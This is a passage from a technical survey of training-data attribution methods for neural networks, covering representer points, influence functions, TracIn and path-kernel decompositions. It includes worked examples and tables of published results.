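Representer points were much faster than influence functions as then implemented. On CIFAR-10, the refit took about 7 seconds, and scoring the whole training set for one test image then took 0.10 seconds. Influence functions took 267 seconds per test image. On the animal photographs, the refit took 12 seconds and each test image took 0.19 seconds, compared with 173 seconds per test image for influence functions.

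Representer points explain a logit, although users often care about the loss or the choice between two classes. The decomposition is linear, so it extends easily to the choice between classes. Subtracting a training example's representer value for the deer class from its value for the antelope class gives that example's share of the difference between the two logits.

Explaining the logit also avoids a problem with influence functions, which multiply every score by the gradient of the test loss. That gradient vanishes when the model is confident and correct. In a sample of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Yeh and colleagues found over 300 for which every training image had an influence of exactly zero. Representer values stayed usable for all of these test images. However, the problem comes from using the loss as the target, and influence functions can target a logit too.

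### The same output, divided differently

A more serious difficulty is that the shares are not unique. In the three-point example, A's activations minus B's plus C's equal the zero vector, so adding any number to A's α, subtracting it from B's and adding it to C's changes neither W nor any prediction. For instance, α = (0, 2, −3) gives A no credit at all, and the test output is still 3. The α values can be changed in this way whenever there are more training examples than activations in the last layer. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) prove the general result in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*. They keep the α from the theorem because it measures how sensitive the loss is to the model's output on each example. That is a reason to prefer one division, but requiring the shares to add up to the output does not rule out the others.

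The refit can therefore change the shares even when it reproduces the model perfectly. Suppose we refit the three-point model to its own outputs of 2, 1 and −1. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, W returns to (2, −1) and every prediction matches the original, but the representer values approach 3.33, 1 and −1.33, so A now outranks B.

*Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives another exact decomposition. It uses least squares to fit a linear model that predicts the targets from the last layer's activations, a(x). The model's prediction is a weighted sum of the training *targets*, whereas representer values use the remaining errors. A training example can therefore get a large share of the prediction even if the model fits it perfectly. Example i's weight in the prediction for x′ is a(xᵢ)ᵀ G⁻¹ a(x′), where G is the sum of a(xᵢ) a(xᵢ)ᵀ over the training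 set. An L2 penalty adds 2λn to the diagonal of G.

| Division of the test output | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representer values from the original training | 2.00 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 3 |
| Representer values after a refit with vanishing penalty | 3.33 | 1.00 | −1.33 | 3 |
| Weighted targets, with the original penalty | 1.88 | 1.50 | −0.38 | 3 |

The penalty matters even more if one trains on the labels. In the example, cutting 2λn from 1 to 0.1 and retraining changes A's representer value from 2 to −7.4, raises B's to 21.3 and lowers C's to −9.2. The output only rises from 3 to 4.7, because most of the large positive and negative values cancel.

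Real networks are sensitive to the penalty too. In *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021) refitted a CIFAR-10 classifier with four penalties between 0.00001 and 0.1. For the test image they show, none of the top three training images under the weakest penalty were in the top three under any other penalty.

Yeh and colleagues answer that a small enough λ brings the refitted model arbitrarily close to the original. Yan and colleagues provide a way to check whether it is close enough for a given input. If none of the refitted model's scores differs from the original's by more than ε, and its top score leads the next by more than 2ε, both models must make the same decision. This argument applies to any refitted last layer, but it guarantees only the same decision. As the example shows, the training examples' shares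 can differ even between models with identical predictions.

### How much does the last layer miss?

The theorem treats the activations as fixed, although the training data also shaped them. A representer value can therefore miss an example that taught the network a useful feature early in training, and so can a gradient score computed only from the final checkpoint.

Tsai and colleagues generalise the method so that the similarity can come from other layers. They start from axioms about how scores should behave. One is that a training example with no effect on its own prediction should have no effect on any other. They prove that a score satisfies five such axioms exactly when it has the form αᵢ K(xᵢ, x′), where αᵢ doesn't depend on the test example and K is a kernel, a similarity function that behaves like a dot product. Representer points use the dot product of last-layer activations as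 K.

They then tested different choices of α and K on small two-class networks. For each test example, they deleted up to 10% of the training set, starting with the examples that had the most negative scores, then retrained and measured how much the model's prediction score rose (higher is better). In the two middle columns below, α is the sum of the training example's loss derivatives over the training steps that used it, weighted by the learning rate. The third column also replaces the last-layer similarity with the dot product of output gradients over all the parameters.

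| Data | Representer points | Last layer, α summed over training | All layers, α summed over training | TracInCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.51 | 3.44 | 3.52 | 4.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.65 | 2.26 | 3.26 | 2.84 |
| Toxic comments | 0.37 | 1.34 | 2.08 | 1.59 |
| News topics | 0.86 | 2.14 | 2.56 | 2.18 |

Representer points performed much worse than TracInCP on all four datasets, but only partly because they use just the last layer. On three of the four, changing α alone closed more of the gap than then also extending the comparison to all layers. Tsai and colleagues suggest that loss derivatives carry little information once training has converged, which would explain why summing them over the training run helps. However, the sum requires a record of training, and not needing one was among the method's attractions.

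### Explaining a class instead of a case

Sui and colleagues also object that different test images can receive the same top training examples. In their CIFAR-10 classifier, four test images with the same predicted class all received the same top three, in the same order. The ranking for a class depends on the test image only through its activations a(x′), which differ little between images in one class, so the training examples with the largest αᵢ a(xᵢ) come first for nearly all of them.

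The four training images that Yeh and colleagues linked to all 12 antelope mistakes may explain those mistakes, or they may be the most inhibitory images for any antelope. Checking whether they are also the most inhibitory images for correctly classified antelopes would distinguish the two explanations.

Sui and colleagues propose a version without the penalty, which they call a local Jacobian expansion. Let W₀ be the trained last layer, and assume training has converged, so that the average gradient there is about zero. Take one small step uphill in the loss to a nearby W₁. A linear approximation of the gradient around W₁ gives

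0 ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(W₁) + H(W₀ − W₁)

where H is the Hessian for the last layer at W₁. Solving for W₀ and multiplying by a(x′) divides the original model's output into n shares:

share of example i = (1/n) [W₁ − H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(W₁)] a(x′)

There is no λ to choose, and the shares refer to the original model rather than a refitted one. The size of the uphill step, set by the learning rate, must be chosen instead, but in the example Sui and colleagues show, the top three training images stayed the same for learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.01. Test images in the same class also received different explanations.

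However, this division of the output is almost uninformative. Every training example gets the same term, W₁ a(x′)/n, and because W₁ is close to W₀, these equal shares add up to nearly the whole output. Only the second term distinguishes the examples, and it is essentially an influence function for the last layer, without the factor for the test loss. Sui and colleagues note the resemblance. For one of their test images, their method and influence functions gave the same top three training images in the same order, and none of these was in the original method's top four. The improvement therefore probably comes from the inverse Hessian.

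The measured gains are small. When 20 to 30% of the labels in a two-class CIFAR-10 training set were flipped, the new version had found about 60 more wrong labels than the original method after checking 40% of the set, an advantage of 3%. The advantage was about 1% on film reviews. The new version also applies to XGBoost, a decision-tree method, where the refit doesn't work. Because it assumes convergence, it is unsuitable for models whose training stopped early to prevent overfitting.

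### Sparse and low-rank models

The proof depends on the L2 penalty because its gradient, 2λW, contains the weights themselves. The L1 penalty, λ Σ|θⱼ|, sets many weights to exactly zero, and its derivative for a nonzero weight is λ times the weight's sign. The size of the weight is lost. Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models*, recover it by multiplying coordinate j of the stationary equation by |θⱼ|, since |θⱼ| times the sign of θⱼ is θⱼ. For a linear model, this gives

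f(x′) = Σᵢ αᵢ Σⱼ |θⱼ| xᵢⱼ x′ⱼ, where αᵢ = −(1/λn) ∂ℓ/∂f at xᵢ

Features with zero weight do not contribute to the similarity, so shared words that the model does not use no longer make two documents count as alike.

On 20,000 newsgroup posts with 1.36 million features, the researchers deleted the 1 to 5% of training examples with the highest scores for a test example and retrained the model. Its output fell by 3.7 on average with the new scores, compared with 2.5 with ordinary representer values and 2.6 with influence functions. The new scores also did better on the two other datasets. They were 25 to 44 times faster to compute than influence functions.

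The same approach works for recommender systems that predict a table of ratings by users for items. The penalty is the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values, which favours tables built from a few underlying patterns. Multiplying the stationary equation from either the left or the right recovers the fitted table, so there are two decompositions. The first divides a predicted rating among other users' ratings of the same item, and the second divides it among the same user's ratings of other items. Each adds up to the whole prediction. The method ranks the terms of both in one list, so for a rating outside the training data, the list adds up to twice the prediction.

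Many recommender systems limit the number of patterns directly and have no such penalty. Tsai and colleagues assume that a similar penalty is implicit and use the same scores, although the theorem no longer guarantees them. The scores still outperformed an approximation to influence functions on Amazon reviews of video games. Removing the 3 to 15 highest-scoring ratings and retraining lowered the prediction by 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the approximation and 0.07 for random removal.

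### Later surrogates

Representer points remain a standard baseline. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists them with influence functions, TracInCP and TRAK as representative gradient-based methods. Most later variants still replace part of the model with a simpler one whose predictions divide cleanly among training examples. *TREX* (2020) extended this approach to ensembles of decision trees.

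Ordinary representer values are rarely exactly zero, so an explanation may involve thousands of images. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) replaces the last layer with a support vector machine, which is trained to separate the classes by a margin while keeping its weights small. Only training examples on the margin or on the wrong side of it affect the solution, so all the others get a score of exactly zero. One setting controls how strictly the margin is enforced, and therefore how many examples get nonzero scores. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the method performed about as well as competing methods with much less computation.

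A representer value can also be divided by feature, because a dot product is a sum over features. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) illustrates this with a linear model that has two features. Only one training point has a nonzero second feature, and the test point's first feature is zero. That training point therefore gets all the credit, and the finer division assigns it to the point's second feature. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (Yolcu et al., 2025) similarly combines its support vector method with feature attribution to explain why a training example is relevant.

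*TICDA* (2026) applies the surrogate idea to models that read a table of labelled rows as part of the input and predict the label of a new row without further training. The model's weights contain nothing learned from those rows, so its last layer cannot be decomposed among them, and the method fits a linear model with an L2 penalty to the network's internal representations of the rows. Every row contributes to the linear model's weights. In the models it covers, each row's representation depends on all the other rows and their labels, so removing one row would change the representations of the rest. A decomposition that keeps the representations fixed cannot capture this effect.

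## Is a network trained by gradient descent a kernel machine?

Representer points write a network's output as a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, but only by treating everything before the last layer as fixed. A predictor with this form is a kernel machine:

f(x′) = b + Σ aᵢ K(x′, xᵢ)

The kernel K measures the similarity of two inputs as the dot product of their feature vectors. Training sets the weights aᵢ and the constant b, which then stay the same for every new input x′. If a whole deep network were a kernel machine, each prediction could be split into contributions from the training examples, and the split would account for every layer. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argues that deep networks are approximately kernel machines, and that they therefore memorise their training data and predict by similarity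 to it.

### The theorem

The proof assumes gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the learning rate goes to zero. The parameters then move continuously instead of in steps. For a loss summed over the training examples,

dθ/dt = −Σ ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θ)

The output on x′ changes only because the parameters change, so the chain rule gives

df(x′)/dt = ∇f(x′) · dθ/dt = −Σ ∇f(x′) · ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θ)

By the chain rule again, each training gradient is gᵢ ∇f(xᵢ), where gᵢ is the loss derivative ∂ℓ/∂f at xᵢ. Therefore

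df(x′)/dt = −Σ gᵢ(t) Kₜ(x′, xᵢ), where Kₜ(x′, xᵢ) = ∇f(x′; θₜ) · ∇f(xᵢ; θₜ)

Kₜ is the tangent kernel at time t. Integrating from the start of training to its end at time T gives

f_T(x′) = f₀(x′) − Σ ∫ gᵢ(t) Kₜ(x′, xᵢ) dt

Each training example now has its own term, which adds up its effect on the output over the whole of training. To reach the form of a kernel machine, Domingos defines the path kernel as the integral of the tangent kernel over training, ∫ Kₜ(x′, xᵢ) dt, and multiplies and divides each term by it:

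f_T(x′) = f₀(x′) + Σ aᵢ ∫ Kₜ(x′, xᵢ) dt, where aᵢ = −∫ gᵢ Kₜ dt / ∫ Kₜ dt

The initial model f₀ plays the part of b, and aᵢ is an average of −gᵢ over training, weighted by the tangent kernel.

### When the tangent kernel never changes

For a linear model f(x) = w · x, the gradient of the output with respect to w is x. The tangent kernel is therefore x · x′ throughout training, and the path kernel is x · x′ times the length of training. Because Kₜ is constant over time, it cancels from the formula for aᵢ, leaving the average of −gᵢ over time. This average is the same for every test input, so a linear model that starts from w = 0 is a true kernel machine.

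Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) point out in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* that for linear regression the formula is also exact with ordinary finite steps. In the two-step run used earlier to illustrate TracIn, for example, each step changes the test output by the learning rate times −g times the dot product of the inputs. The step on A adds 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1, and the step on B adds 0.1 × (−0.1) × 1.5 = −0.015. The sum is 0.085, exactly the trained model's output.

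Under a suitable scaling of the parameters, a deep network's tangent kernel changes less during training as its layers get wider, and in the limit of infinite width it stays constant. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) uses this to show that an infinitely wide network trained with the right loss is equivalent to a support vector machine. For a network of finite width m, the paper proves that the gap between the two models' outputs shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m. But *The Quantum Path Kernel* (Incudini, Grossi and colleagues, 2022) cites a result that the tangent kernel is constant only for models that are linear in their parameters.

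### Weights that depend on the input

In any other network, the tangent kernel changes during training, so it no longer cancels from aᵢ. The weight aᵢ on a training example then depends on the test input, as does f₀(x′). Chen and colleagues object that the result can be "much more complex than a typical kernel machine".

Suppose training has two stages of equal length, and −gᵢ for some training example falls from 3 in the first stage to 1 in the second as the model learns to fit it. For one test input, the tangent kernel with this example is 1 and then 3. The path kernel is 4 and the example contributes 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6, so its weight is 1.5. For another test input, the tangent kernel is 3 and then 1. The path kernel is again 4, but the contribution is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10, so the weight is 2.5. No fixed weight can produce both contributions, because the path kernel is the same for both inputs.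 If the tangent kernel is 1 and then −1, the path kernel is zero but the contribution is 2, so no weight works.

If the weights and b may depend on the input, the form also fits any function f, with b(x) = f(x) and every weight zero. The informative part of the theorem is the integral before Domingos rearranges it.

In slides for a talk, *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, Domingos replies that the coefficients depend on x′ "but only through kernels". This is true, since x′ enters aᵢ only through the values of Kₜ. But predicting the output then requires the tangent kernel at every moment of training, not just a single similarity for each training example.

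Another version in the slides moves gᵢ inside the kernel and sets every weight to −1. This makes the weights constant, but the result is not a true kernel, because a kernel must be symmetric and here the similarity between two inputs depends on which one is the training example. Chen and colleagues use a related construction for losses whose derivative never changes sign. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) reject it in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* because it also lacks symmetry.

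Courtois and colleagues suggest a weaker statement that needs no such correction. At each moment in training, the network's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine, with weights −gᵢ(t) and kernel Kₜ. The trained network is the initial network plus the sum of these changes.

### An exact version for finite steps

Real training takes finite steps, and gradient flow only approximates them. Bell and colleagues remove this error by following the path that the parameters actually took. Between one step and the next, they draw a straight line from θₛ to θₛ₊₁ and integrate the test input's output gradient along it. They hold the training gradients fixed at their values at θₛ, because the optimiser computed them there and used them for the whole step. For full-batch gradient descent, the change in the output over the step is then exactly

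f(x′; θₛ₊₁) − f(x′; θₛ) = −η Σ gᵢ(s) [∫₀¹ ∇f(x′; θₛ + u(θₛ₊₁ − θₛ)) du] · ∇f(xᵢ; θₛ)

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to a straight line, so it doesn't require small steps or wide layers. Adding up the steps shows that the trained network is exactly a sum of kernel machines, one for each step.

Bell and colleagues prove that the sum reduces to a single kernel machine if the loss derivatives gᵢ stay constant throughout training. These derivatives normally shrink as the model learns, but for classifiers they can be kept constant by treating the final log-softmax, which turns logits into log-probabilities, as part of the network. The cross-entropy loss is then minus the log-probability of the correct class, so its derivative is always −1 for that class and 0 for the others. The reduction fails for squared error because its derivatives change as the predictions change.

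Counting the log-softmax this way still leaves the loss term in the attribution. The gradient of a log-probability contains one minus the probability of the correct class, so this factor has only moved from the weight into the kernel.

The initial output must also be the same for every input, which Bell and colleagues arrange by setting the last layer's initial weights to zero. The kernel must treat training and test inputs differently, because it fixes one gradient and integrates the other. To keep the kernel symmetric, they tag each input as a training or test point, so the same image can have two different feature vectors.

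They tested the formula on a small network that separates three clusters of points in 100 dimensions. Approximating each integral with 100 points along the line reproduced the network's outputs to machine precision. On handwritten digits, the result was very sensitive to the number of points. They used 200 and found that a single point per step, the approximation used in earlier work, did not match the network accurately.

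*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) extends the exact formula to mini-batches, momentum and AdamW. Under AdamW, the training side of each step contains all the earlier gradients, discounted by age and rescaled for each parameter. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters at each step, has a separate term that is not attributed to any training example. The table shows how often the reconstructed output led to the same decision as the trained model.

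| Model and task | 10 points per step | 100 points per step |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, cats and dogs | 99.7% | 100% |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 99.8% | 100% |
| One-layer Transformer, addition modulo 113 | 74.8% | 100% |

They also applied the method to EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. Only 37 checkpoints were available, so they simulated one update at each, using a new batch of text. The updates changed the test loss by −0.0006 on average, and the formula reproduced the changes with an average error of 0.00000004. This confirms that the calculation works at that size, but it accounts only for the simulated updates, not the thousands of real ones between checkpoints.

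### Does the form imply memorisation?

Domingos takes the theorem as evidence against the common view that deep networks discover new representations of their data. His slides describe the networks as "just kernel machines with a particular kernel". But most kernel methods use a kernel chosen before training, while the path kernel depends on the whole path the parameters take during training, which the training data shapes. Incudini and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, and use the path kernel because it can capture features learned during training.

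Courtois and colleagues tested how well an image network generalizes beyond its training data by training it to fill in the inside of a closed outline, a task that a simple counting rule solves perfectly. The network reached almost 100% accuracy on shapes like those in training, but for one shape that was more complicated, its answer and the correct one shared only 51% of their combined area. The researchers see this as the limited interpolation they would expect from the theorem. However, the theorem doesn't predict this failure, because it lets the weights vary with the input, which puts no limit on what the network does far from its data.

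The Transformer in Eichin and colleagues' study shows that the existence of an exact decomposition is no evidence that a network has merely memorised its training data. The Transformer had learned nearly all of its 4,000 training sums by about step 800, when its accuracy on new sums was still close to zero. By step 1,939 it got every test sum right. The exact decomposition applies equally at both stages, but the pattern of influence changed between them. Training sums increasingly affected test sums according to how their answers were spaced around the cycle of 113, so the decomposition can help show what a network learned.

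### TracInCP as a coarse path sum

If the test gradient is taken only at the start of each step, the exact formula becomes

f_N(x′) ≈ f₀(x′) − Σₜ Σᵢ ηₜ gᵢ(t) Kₜ(x′, xᵢ)

Courtois and colleagues prove that the error is at most on the order of the sum of the squared learning rates. This formula divides the output, while TracIn divides the drop in test loss. To get from one to the other, multiply each term by h(t), the derivative of the test loss with respect to the output, and reverse the sign so that drops count as positive:

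ηₜ h(t) Kₜ(x′, xᵢ) gᵢ(t)

TracIn's term for one training step corresponds to one step of the path-kernel decomposition, multiplied by the loss derivatives for the training and test examples. TracInCP samples only a few checkpoints, so it is a coarse approximation to the decomposition with those derivatives included.

TracIn uses the test error at the start of each step, and the integral corrects this by following the error as it changes during the step. In the two-step run, the test error goes from −1 to −0.9 during the step on A and averages −0.95, while the output rises by 0.1. The true fall in loss is therefore 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, compared with the 0.1 TracIn gave. During the step on B, the error averages −0.9075 and the output falls by 0.015, so the loss rises by 0.0136, slightly more than TracIn's 0.0135.

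The integral also divides the effect of a batch exactly among its examples, which Pruthi and colleagues saw no obvious way to do. A plain gradient step is a sum of the moves due to each example, so the integral is also a sum over examples. This division depends on following the line between the two sets of parameters. Bell and colleagues note that changing the parameters one at a time is an equally valid path and gives the same output. However, each example's share of the batch's effect can differ between the two paths.

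Eichin and colleagues ranked the training steps of a run on handwritten digits by how much each changed the loss on held-out images, then reconstructed the model's predictions from only the top-ranked steps. The reconstructed predictions stayed close to the model's when they kept the top 60% of steps, but accuracy declined when they kept fewer. TracInCP usually samples a much smaller share of the steps.

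### Accounting for one run, forecasting another

The exact decomposition shows how one training run built up one output. It doesn't predict the output of a run without a given example, because removing the example would also change the later steps. In the two-step run, A's share of the output is 0.1. Without A, the parameters would still be zero when training reached B, so the model would already fit B and the final output would be 0. Removing A therefore lowers the output by 0.085 rather than 0.1.

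AdamW adds another difficulty because it divides each parameter's step by a quantity that depends partly on the current batch. Eichin and colleagues treat this divisor as fixed. But removing an example also changes the divisor, so the example's share of a step differs from the effect of dropping it from the batch. Deng and colleagues account for this in their formulas by subtracting the example's gradient before AdamW processes the batch, instead of subtracting its share from the resulting step.

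Eichin and colleagues tested how well their exact scores predict the results of retraining. On cats and dogs, with models retrained on random halves of the data, the scores had an LDS of 0.06, compared with 0.05 for both TracIn and a single-model version of TRAK. All three methods did so poorly on this task that the small differences between them mean little. On handwritten digits, the exact scores performed about as well as TracIn, and TRAK did better than both except when only about 0.1% of the data was left out. Overall, describing the training run exactly did not clearly improve predictions. Eichin and colleagues point out that LDS concerns the average training run, while their scores describe a specific one.

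### Surrogates with a single kernel

Another approach is to imitate the trained network with a real kernel machine, whose weights don't depend on the test input. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, compute a tangent kernel from the final model only, so they need no record of training, and then fit new weights to the training labels. The kernel sums the dot products of the output gradients over the classes and divides by the gradients' lengths. Each training example's score is its fitted weight times its similarity to the test input, plus an equal share of the kernel machine's constant term. However, the kernel machine only approximates the network.

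A kernel built from a network's gradients can predict accurately without reflecting anything the network learned, so accuracy alone doesn't show that the kernel describes the trained network well. In *Gradient Kernel Regression*, Calder (2021) fitted a kernel regression to the gradients of a network that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. The regression was already 99% accurate when the network had random parameters and was no more accurate than chance.

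Engel and colleagues instead measure whether the surrogate and the network rank test inputs in the same order by the probability they give to the correct class. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.70 and 0.88 for eight combinations of model and dataset. Some of this agreement would appear between any two good classifiers, because both find the same inputs easy. The comparison between kernels is more informative:

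| Kernel | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | BERT, grammatical acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent kernel, divided by gradient lengths | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| The same, with randomly projected gradients | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Tangent kernel without the division | 0.66 | 0.5 |
| Last-layer activations | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The ranking of the kernels depends on the measure. When Engel and colleagues counted how often the surrogate reproduced the network's mistakes on the BERT task, the kernel built from last-layer activations scored 0.91 and the tangent kernel scored 0.67.

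In the surrogates built on the tangent kernel, the highest-scoring training images together contributed little to a prediction compared with the many lower-scoring ones. Engel and colleagues conclude that showing a user only the top few images can mislead, although they think dividing by gradient length partly explains why the contributions are so spread out.

They also tested whether the kernels could trace planted data. They put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed those images' labels to one target class. They then flagged a test image as poisoned if at least three of its five most similar training images were poisoned. With the tangent kernel, this rule caught every poisoned test image, and 99.99% of the images it flagged were poisoned. The version without the division did almost exactly as well, even though its surrogate's correlation with the network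 on poisoned images was only 0.13, compared with 0.57 for the tangent kernel's surrogate. The rule uses only the similarities, not the fitted weights, so a kernel can find the planted examples even when the surrogate built on it matches the network poorly.

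## Why do outliers and high-loss examples dominate the rankings?

In the comparison by Engel and colleagues, kernels that divided out the lengths of the gradients tracked their networks' confidence better than the same kernels without the division. Length also has a large effect on attribution rankings, because a gradient dot product is the product of two norms and a cosine:

∇ℓ(z′) · ∇ℓ(z) = ‖∇ℓ(z′)‖ × ‖∇ℓ(z)‖ × cosine

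For one test example at one checkpoint, the test gradient's norm is the same in every score, so the ranking depends on the training gradient's norm times the cosine of its angle with the test gradient. If the test gradient has norm 1, a training gradient with norm 10 that is almost perpendicular to it (cosine 0.05) scores 0.5. It outranks a training gradient with norm 0.2 that points in nearly the same direction as the test gradient (cosine 0.95), which scores 0.19.

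A cosine cannot exceed 1, but gradient norms in a trained network can differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. A training example with a very large gradient can therefore reach the top of the ranking even if its gradient is only slightly aligned with the test example's. The cosine still determines the sign of the score, so the same training example can be a leading proponent of one test example and a leading opponent of another.

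### Where long gradients come from

For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the gradient for the last layer's weights is (p − e) aᵀ. Here p is the vector of class probabilities, e has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere, and a is the activation vector. The norm of this gradient is ‖p − e‖ times ‖a‖. With two classes, the first factor, the residual, is √2 times one minus the probability of the label:

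| Probability given to the label | Loss | Residual ‖p − e‖ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0014 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.141 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.707 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 1.400 |

With equal activations, the gradient in the bottom row is nearly 1,000 times as long as the one in the top row. Going from a probability of 0.5 to 0.01 only doubles the residual, which can never exceed √2, but going from 0.5 to 0.999 divides it by 500. High-loss examples therefore dominate largely because the gradients of well-fitted examples are close to zero.

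Large activations also lengthen the gradient. An input whose activation vector is twice as long has a gradient twice as long, if the predicted probabilities are the same. For an earlier layer, the chain rule multiplies the residual by the weights and activations between that layer and the output.

Mislabelled examples have large residuals because correctly labelled examples of the same kind push the model towards a different answer. Atypical inputs tend to have large residuals because few other examples help the model fit them. In both cases the gradient shrinks once the network has memorised the example.

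*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) proves a general version of the link between loss and gradient length. If a model has one output and its loss is smooth, strictly convex, and either symmetric about zero or always decreasing, then an example with a lower loss always has a loss derivative of smaller magnitude. With several classes, an example with a higher loss can have a smaller residual. An example with probability 0.5 on its label and 0.5 on one other class has a residual of length 0.707. Another, with 0.4 on its label and the rest spread evenly over nine other classes, has a higher loss but a residual of length 0.632.

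### Examples and checkpoints that vanish

Gradient-based methods also show the reverse effect, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call the "low-loss penalty". They give a low score to an example that the model fits confidently, however much it influenced the model. Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrate this with 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes, to which they added 150 handwritten zeros labelled as airplanes. Networks trained on the photographs alone misclassified new zeros about half the time. Networks also trained on the 150 zeros classified every new zero as an airplane, so those 150 images determined the prediction.

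In one experiment, researchers trained 30 networks on a mix of photographs and images of zeros. They then used influence functions, representer points, TracIn and TracInCP to rank the training images by how much they mattered for a new zero. None of the four methods consistently placed the training zeros in its top five, and influence functions ranked frogs first. The zeros were so easy to learn that their losses were generally several orders of magnitude below those of the photographs.

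The zeros influence the model here as a group. As with duplicate examples, deleting just one would probably change nothing, so a low score for each zero is a reasonable estimate of its leave-one-out influence. But a user looking for the training examples that led the model to classify zeros as airplanes would get a list of photographs instead of the zeros.

TracIn and TracInCP did better than the two methods that use only the final model, because they include steps from early in training, when the zeros' loss was still high. TracInCP did best. It scores every example at every checkpoint, so the random order of the batches does not directly affect its scores. However, both sums give more weight to early training, because each term contains both the training residual and the test residual. If both residuals fall from 0.5 to 0.01 during training, their product falls from 0.25 to 0.0001, a factor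 of 2,500. Learning-rate schedules often reduce late terms further. In the CIFAR-10 run by Pruthi and colleagues, the learning rate ended at a thousandth of its peak. Late checkpoints therefore add little, and an example that the model learned before the first saved checkpoint may receive a score near zero.

### The same examples for different queries

Unrelated test examples often receive the same training examples as their explanation. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) measured this for influence functions, which use the same training gradients. In a logistic regression on handwritten digits, only 2,704 different training images were the strongest proponent of any of the 10,000 test images. Picking a training image at random for each test image would have given about 9,200. The model gave these 2,704 images' own labels an average probability of 0.168, so it misclassified many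 of them. A small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 gave 2,279 different images, with an average probability of 0.431 for their own labels.

Another of their models predicts the language of a surname. It correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian, and the six strongest proponents of that prediction, including Nasikan, Bakai and Jugai, were all Russian names that the model misclassified as Japanese. These names may well have affected the prediction, but they have little visible connection to "Vasyukov" in particular.

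Pruthi and colleagues had the same problem with TracIn, so they removed misclassified training examples before displaying their results for encyclopedia articles and ImageNet photographs. They explain that these examples have large gradients and are strong proponents or opponents of many different test examples, and therefore do little to distinguish one test example from another. For the encyclopedia articles, where training accuracy was 95.5%, the filter excluded about 25,000 of the 560,000 training examples. The filter is crude because it keeps examples that the model classifies correctly by a narrow margin, whose gradients can be nearly as large.

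### A poor explanation or a wrong estimate?

An outlier can be a poor explanation of a particular prediction even if its estimated effect is correct. Barshan and colleagues checked the estimated effects for 100 test images by retraining the digit classifier without each image's strongest proponent. Removing the example chosen by influence functions raised the test image's loss by 0.0106 on average. Removing the one chosen by relative influence, their alternative that discounts an example's overall effect on the model, raised it by 0.0084 or 0.0086, depending on the version. The differences between these increases are within the margin of error. Removing the test image's nearest neighbour raised the loss by only 0.0048.

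The outliers' effects were therefore real, at least in this model. But removing them also moved the parameters about ten times as far as removing the examples chosen by relative influence, and changed the training losses more than ten times as much. This supports the complaint that outliers are unspecific, but not the complaint that their scores are too high. Isonuma and Titov nevertheless cite this work for the claim that large gradients cause outliers' influence to be overestimated.

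*Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues, 2021) explains geometrically why removing an outlier can have broad effects. A typical example's gradient tends to point in directions of high curvature, where the rest of the data constrains the parameters, so removing the example moves them only slightly and affects only similar test examples. An outlier's gradient may point in flat directions, where little else constrains the parameters. Removing the outlier then moves them a long way, in a direction that overlaps with the gradients of many test examples. The inverse Hessian amplifies gradient components in these flat directions, so adding it to the score does not stop outliers from dominating the rankings and may make the problem worse.

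Deep networks can also absorb an unusual example without changing much else. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, provide the best evidence because they measured influence by retraining rather than from gradients. They trained 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and 2,000 on subsets of ImageNet. An example's memorisation score is how much more often networks predict its label correctly when trained with it than without it. A training example's influence on a test example is the same difference, measured on the test example.

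About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Many of these images were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled, but removing the whole group lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random.

Their benefits were narrow, however. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs covered 888 test images, and for 774 of them only one training image had such an effect. Removing all the training images in these pairs had the following result:

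| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| The 888 affected images | 72.14% | 45.38% |
| Whole test set | 76.06% | 73.52% |

The affected images accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. There was almost no net effect on other images, though small gains and losses among them could have cancelled out. The strongest pairs were mostly near duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of those just looked very similar.

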